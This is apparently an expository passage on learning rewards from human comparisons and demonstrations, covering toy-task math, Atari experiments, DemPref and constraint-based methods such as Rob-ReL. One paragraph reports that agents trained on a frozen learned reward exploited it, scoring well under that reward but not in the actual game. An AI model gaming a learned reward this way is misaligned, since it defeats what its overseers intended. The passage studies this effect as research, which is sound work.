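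But if f ≤ g, g adds nothing once the learner has unlimited data from f. This is true of many pairs of sources. Boltzmann comparisons of whole trajectories from any start states already reveal everything that recorded Boltzmann-rational demonstrations do, and Boltzmann regret comparisons are consistent with the same rewards as the demonstrator's policy. Skalse and colleagues caution that most data sources appear to have similar kinds of ambiguity in a fixed environment, and suggest reducing it with data from several environments instead.

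### A demonstration that limits the offset

Equal-length comparisons and optimal demonstrations meet the theorem's condition in the two-state task. One-step comparisons can't distinguish the rewards (−1, 0) from (1, 2), although the optimal action differs between them. The rewards (−1, 0) and (−2, 0) lead to the same optimal demonstrations, but people's answers to comparisons differ.

Suppose that comparing one finish with one stay has shown that y − x = 1, which leaves the reward offset unknown. An optimal demonstrator then finishes, which shows that d > 0. Substituting y = x + 1 gives

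0.1(x + 1) − x > 0, so x < 1/9.

The rewards that fit both sources lie on half of a line, which includes (−1, 0) and (0.1, 1.1) but excludes (1, 2). All of them make finishing optimal at γ = 0.9, which the demonstration alone had already shown. The comparisons help if the discount factor changes. At γ = 0.95, finishing is best when x < 1/19, so only rewards with x between 1/19 and 1/9 would mislead the agent.

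One demonstration sets this limit only if the demonstrator is certain to act optimally. If the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, finishing at once is about 2,200 times as likely under (−1, 0) as under (1, 2), but only 2.4 times as likely as under (0.2, 1.2). Unlimited demonstrations from this person give 0.1y − x = 1, as before. Combined with y − x = 1, this leaves only (−1, 0).

The learner can do almost as well without knowing β, if β is the same in both tasks. The comparisons then give β(y − x) = 1 and the demonstrations give β(0.1y − x) = 1. Subtracting gives y = 0, so x = −1/β and only the scale is unknown. If β can differ between the tasks, the learner learns only that y > x and d > 0.

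Using both kinds of data can also help an agent choose well when the odds change. In the earlier example, the agent chooses between a safe action worth 0 and an even gamble. If an optimal demonstrator always gambles, the average of the two outcomes is above 0. If people who never err also prefer winning to losing, a higher chance of winning raises that average, so the gamble remains the best action. The demonstrations alone would also fit a reward of −10 for winning and 11 for losing, and a higher chance of winning would then make the gamble worse. With only the comparisons, the reward could be 1 for winning and −10 for losing, which would make the gamble a mistake even with a 90% chance of winning.

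### Experiments from 2018 to 2020

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) ran the first large experiment on combining comparisons with demonstrations, aiming to save human time and help agents explore. They trained agents on nine games. Each agent first learned to imitate recordings of an expert player. It then trained on a reward that a neural network learned from comparisons of 1.7-second clips, and the comparisons continued as the agent improved. In some runs, the researchers also used the demonstrations to train the reward, by pairing clips of the expert with clips of the early agent and automatically marking the expert's as better.

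About 1,000 comparisons were enough to beat imitation alone in seven of the nine games. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score. In Q\*bert, agents with demonstrations and 1,100 comparisons did better than agents with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations. With demonstrations, automatic labels and 3,400 comparisons, even the worst game had a better normalised score than the median game with 6,800 comparisons alone.

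These gains are weak evidence that demonstrations resolved ambiguity about the reward. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents made no progress from comparisons alone, because random play rarely reaches parts of the game worth comparing. The demonstrations took the agent to those parts. All clips had the same length, and the researchers hid the ends of episodes from the agent, so adding a constant to the reward could not affect its behaviour.

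Adding a second kind of data sometimes made results worse. In Enduro, where the expert played relatively poorly, demonstrations lowered the score. In Private Eye, comparisons made an agent that had learned by imitation perform much worse, unless the researchers also used the demonstrations to label clips. A program made most of the comparisons, using the game score. When contractors made them instead, results were similar in most games but clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong.

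Ibarz and colleagues also froze the reward learned in a successful run and used it to train a new agent. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agent did much worse because it found behaviour that scored highly under the learned reward but not in the game. The original agents had avoided this problem because annotators could mark down such behaviour as it appeared. Training with both demonstrations and comparisons can therefore produce a good agent without producing a reward that is safe to reuse.

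*Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* introduced DemPref in 2019, a method for robots that uses demonstrations to learn the reward itself. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* extended it in 2020. The reward is a weighted sum of known features. The learner starts with a range of possible weights, uses demonstrations to work out which are more probable, and then chooses comparison questions to narrow them down further.

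The 2020 paper proves that collecting demonstrations first is the most efficient order. The robot can choose questions about whatever the demonstrations left unclear, but it can't control what people demonstrate. The paper also warns against questions that are informative only in theory. If a car is learning how fast to merge and treats every speed from 20 to 30 mph as equally likely, asking someone to choose between 24.9 and 25.1 mph would divide the possibilities in half, but a person couldn't tell the two speeds apart.

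In the robot study described earlier, training took about 30 minutes of human time. The 15 participants rated the robot trained with DemPref as better at learning what they wanted than the one trained on demonstrations alone, and they preferred using DemPref. In simulation, DemPref also learned more efficiently than a standard method that used only comparisons.

DemPref's formula for demonstrations discards some of the information in them. It multiplies the probability of each set of weights by exp(β × the demonstration's return), without dividing by a term for the other trajectories the person could have chosen. In the two-state task, a demonstration of finishing at once would make high values of y more probable but provide no direct information about x. The update would ignore the person's choice of finishing over staying, which is the evidence that limits the offset.

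### When the two sources conflict

Combining the two kinds of data assumes that the demonstrations and the answers reflect the same reward. The 2020 paper cites a study in which people wanted autonomous cars to drive more timidly than they drove themselves. A learner that assumes one reward would then look for a compromise between how people drive and how they want to be driven.

Using both kinds of data can reveal that one of the learner's assumptions is wrong, though not which one. For example, if comparisons of whole trajectories give d = 1 but an apparently optimal demonstrator always stays, no reward fits both.

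Other conflicts don't show up as a poor fit to the data. The person who wrongly believed that the "finish" button was broken pressed each button half the time, which suggests that d = 0. If one-step comparisons give y − x = 1, the learner can fit both sources perfectly with the reward (1/9, 10/9). An agent trained on this reward has no reason to prefer finishing to staying. The true reward, (−1, 0), is consistent with the comparisons alone, but adding the demonstrations rules it out.

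### Constraints instead of a noise model

Newer methods keep the whole set of rewards that fit both sources. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes this set with linear inequalities. For demonstrations, it uses a version of the earlier condition for optimal demonstrators. Since the recorded data is finite, the method estimates how often the demonstrator takes each action and allows the demonstrator to be slightly suboptimal.

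Each comparison adds one more inequality:

G(preferred trajectory) ≥ G(other trajectory) − ε.

The slack ε allows for inconsistent answers. If someone prefers finishing immediately in one answer and staying once in another, a learner with ε = 0 must conclude that d = 0. With a larger ε, other rewards remain possible.

This method needs no β or noise curve, so a wrong choice of either can't cause errors. But it doesn't use what error rates show about the size of reward gaps.

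A reward of zero everywhere satisfies all these inequalities, so the learner needs a way to avoid it. Kim and colleagues suggest choosing the reward that most favours the expert over a random policy. They also suggest asking people how strongly they prefer one trajectory over another and requiring a minimum gap between the two trajectories' returns.

It matters which pairs have this gap. In the two-state task, requiring one finish to beat one stay by 0.5 rules out (0, 0) but still allows (0.1, 1), under which finishing and staying are equally good. Requiring finishing at once to beat staying once by 0.5 rules out both, because the difference between those returns is d.

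Kim and colleagues tested the method in random tasks with ten states and two actions, with 200 experiments for each amount of data. Adding comparisons to demonstrations brought the agent's behaviour closer to optimal, and answers that included the strength of the preference helped more than simple choices. In a separate test with comparisons alone, their method also beat one that assumed Boltzmann noise. But the simulated people in that test made no mistakes, so the competing method's assumption about noise was wrong.

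### Choosing for the worst case

Once a learner has the set of rewards that fit its data, it still has to decide how to use them. Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, applies their worst-case approach to the question of how much higher one policy's expected return is than another's. It accepts demonstrations, comparisons of trajectories and comparisons of policies. A reward fits a demonstration if the demonstrator's expected return is within a chosen distance of the best possible, and it fits a comparison if the preferred option has at least as high a return as the other.

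The algorithm has four steps:

1. From recordings of each policy, estimate how often it takes each action in each state at each step.
2. Explore the environments in which people gave demonstrations, to estimate the transition probabilities. The learner needs these to work out the best return a demonstrator could have achieved.
3. Search the rewards that satisfy every constraint for the largest difference between the two policies' returns, M, and the smallest, m. The search alternates between adjusting the reward and adjusting the penalties for breaking constraints.
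4. Report the midpoint, (M + m)/2, as the answer and half the range, (M − m)/2, as the largest possible error.

Lazzati and Metelli prove that the amounts of data and computation needed grow only polynomially with the size of the task and the accuracy required. They assume that some reward satisfies every constraint by some margin. No reward can do this if the learner requires a demonstrator to be perfectly optimal, because no return can exceed the best one. The learner must therefore allow at least a small shortfall from the best return.

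In one example, a simulated person, Alice, values three items on a three-lane road: a ball at 0.7, a square at 0.1 and a triangle at 0.2. The learner receives one demonstration, two policy comparisons and three trajectory comparisons, and must estimate how much Alice prefers always steering right to always steering left. The rewards that fit this data give differences from −0.62 to 1.02. Rob-ReL outputs the midpoint, 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. The true difference is 0.39. An algorithm that picked an arbitrary reward from the set could be wrong by as much as 1.64.

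The range includes zero, so these six pieces of feedback don't even show which policy Alice prefers. Lazzati and Metelli meant the example as an illustration and didn't test how much wider the range would be with only one kind of data.

The table makes that comparison for the two-state task, assuming that the true reward is (−1, 0), β = 1 and all rewards lie between −10 and 10. The third column gives the worst-case error in the best prediction of the return from finishing at once. The last column gives the most an agent could lose by finishing at once if the discount factor rose to 0.95.

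| Data at γ = 0.9 | Rewards that fit | Error in predicted return | Loss at γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step comparisons | y − x = 1 | 9.5 | 170 |
| Optimal demonstrations | x < 0.1y | 10 | 10 |
| Both of these | y − x = 1 and x < 1/9 | 5.1 | 1.1 |
| One-step comparisons and Boltzmann-rational demonstrations | Only (−1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
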